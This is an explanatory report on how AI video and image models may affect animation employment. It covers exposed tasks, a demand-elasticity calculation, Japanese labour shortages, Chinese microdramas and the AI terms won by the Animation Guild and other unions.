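In a September 2026 essay, Jeffrey Katzenberg, whose 90% forecast implied enormous job losses, urged artists to negotiate for consent, credit and pay as AI spreads. Lang (2026), in *Katzenberg On AI In Animation, Artist Jobs, And Compensation*, notes that he left questions about displaced jobs mostly unanswered.

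### Which animation jobs are most exposed

American statistics count all animators together, so they can't show what has happened to in-between and clean-up artists. Much of that work had already moved to Asia, and if a model now does it, most of the people who lose work will be in places like Seoul and the American count will hardly change. Indonesia, where the animation association is worried about lay-offs, has no figures on this either.

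*Twins Hinahima* still needed background artists to touch up the model's paintings, but probably fewer than usual. If other directors can plan simple commissions as quickly as the one who tried *AnimAgents* on an advertisement, storyboard artists could lose most of that work, but probably much less of their work on original series.

In CVL's survey, 44% of film, television and animation managers expected AI to affect 3D modelling, the highest share for any task. Another 39% expected it to affect character and environment design, 37% compositing, and 27% animation and rigging. The survey dates from 2023, before video models were usable, and managers would probably rank animation higher now.

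AI's effect on animation jobs depends on seniority as well as task. Gaskell's dissertation on British animation, *You need to embrace it, it's coming*, found that perceptions of AI's impact differed greatly by role and rank. The sample was too small and selective to show how common each view is. But the pattern fits the crews on *Gods Don't Give Gifts* and *La triste figura*, where directors and leads kept their authority and nobody drew in-betweens.

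### Fewer hours per minute, or more minutes

Employment in animation, measured in hours of work, is the number of finished minutes multiplied by the hours each one takes. If AI cuts the hours per minute to a fifth and the industry makes the same amount of animation, employment falls by 80%. Employment stays level only if the industry makes five times as much.

Cheaper animation should increase demand, but the price falls by less than the hours of labour do. Suppose wages are 80% of a studio's costs and AI removes 80% of the labour. Wages fall to 16% of the old budget, while other costs stay at 20%. If computing adds another 10%, each minute costs 46% of what it did. To keep the same number of people employed, buyers would have to order five times as many minutes, which would raise total spending on animation to 2.3 times its old level. That requires a price elasticity of about 2, meaning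 that a 1% cut in price increases sales by about 2%.

Television is unlikely to grow that much, because viewers' time and broadcasters' slots are fixed. Cheaper animation could still expand into advertising, education, games and languages with too few speakers to support a studio. TRANS7's folktales may be an example, if the channel would otherwise have made something other than animation.

Chinese microdramas are the best available test of whether output can grow fast enough to make up for the work AI saves. Their makers are releasing about 20 times as many titles a year as in 2025. But an AI title takes 30 to 50 person-days, while an ordinary one takes 1,200 to 1,500. Even with 20 times as many titles, replacing all the ordinary ones with AI titles would have left only 40% to 85% of the original work. Animators had done little of that work, so they could have gained from the boom, but it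 may not last because most titles lose money.

The makers of *Twins Hinahima* justified using AI by saying that Japanese producers can't find enough animators, and Netflix gave a similar reason for *Dog and Boy*. If nobody is available to do the work, using a model for it displaces no one at first. But the shortage is also partly due to low pay. Kazuya Masumoto's ideal budget, which would pay everyone properly, was 60% above the estimate for an ordinary episode. A studio that can get in-betweens from a model has less reason to raise wages. *Twins Hinahima* and *Dog and Boy* were each a single short, so neither shows what happened to Japanese animators as a group.

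AI could make the shortage worse in the long run. Japanese animators traditionally start by drawing in-betweens, and Junji Murata says it takes ten years to become fully competent. CVL warned that cutting entry-level jobs would leave too few qualified people for senior posts over the next 10 to 20 years. Studios would then struggle to find the experienced animators whom Cris Fudge considers essential for judging AI-generated movement.

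Companies that specialise in AI production, such as Dashverse and StoReel, together employ hundreds of people, which supports the argument that demand will grow. But American employers cut about 10,000 special effects artists and animators between 2023 and 2025, and many of the new jobs are in India or China and require different skills.

Job losses can also be hard to classify when a company changes hands. Technicolor, which owned the effects studios MPC and The Mill, collapsed in 2025. Cartoon Brew reports that TransPerfect, which it calls their "new AI parent company", has since folded MPC into The Mill. The collapse came before TransPerfect took over, but the new owner may decide how many artists come back.

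McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production* forecasts that AI will influence about 20% of spending on original content over five years. Several executives told McKinsey that AI output was not yet good enough to cause meaningful disruption. If they were right, AI can't have caused most of the earlier job losses, but models have since improved enough that the executives might answer differently now.

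### What the unions have won

The Animation Guild's members ratified their current contract in December 2024, with 76.1% in favour, according to TheWrap's *Animation Guild Ratifies New Contract With Studios and Streamers*. Los Angeles Times' *Animation Guild ratifies contract with Hollywood studios despite AI concerns* (2024) reports pay rises of 7%, 4% and 3.5% over three years and AI terms that include notification and consultation. These terms give artists a chance to object, but a studio can still go ahead after consulting them.

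Three members of the Animation Guild's negotiating committee, including Mike Rianda, who directed *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*, said they would vote against the deal because they thought its AI terms were too weak (Animation Magazine, 2024). AI had been union members' top priority going into the talks, according to *The Animation Guild Releases GenAI Study*, an account of a year's work by the union's AI task force. A petition supporting the guild during the talks included the phrase "unprecedented levels of unemployment" but gave no figure.

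The Guild has since looked for protection outside the contract. Steve Kaplan, its business representative, promised to lobby for legislation and for tax incentives for human-made work. Unlike notification, a tax incentive could reduce the cost advantage that makes AI attractive.

In 2025 the union joined a coalition of animation organisations from several countries that called AI an "immediate threat" to jobs, according to People's World's *Hollywood labor wins* (2026). After Disney announced its deal with OpenAI, the Guild published an open letter saying that animators deserved to know how the company would use their past work, Cartoon Brew reported.

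Other unions have also negotiated AI terms. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA put a television animation deal with expanded AI protections to its members in October 2026, according to Lang's *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (2026). Lang's *Apple Studios VFX Workers Secure First IATSE Union Contract* (2026) reports that visual-effects workers at Apple Studios also won AI protections. Voice actors are in a stronger position than animators because several makers of AI films still choose to hire them.

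In American film and sound recording, union members fell from 17.3% of employees in 2022 to 11.0% in 2025. The Guild's contract binds only the employers that sign it, so the Guild can bargain with Disney over how it introduces AI, but not with Higgsfield's crew in Almaty or with someone making a series at home. If audiences accept their work, strict terms at the big studios could protect jobs there for a while but also send more commissions elsewhere. The contract runs until 2027, so the next negotiation will be the first since video models became good enough to make whole films.
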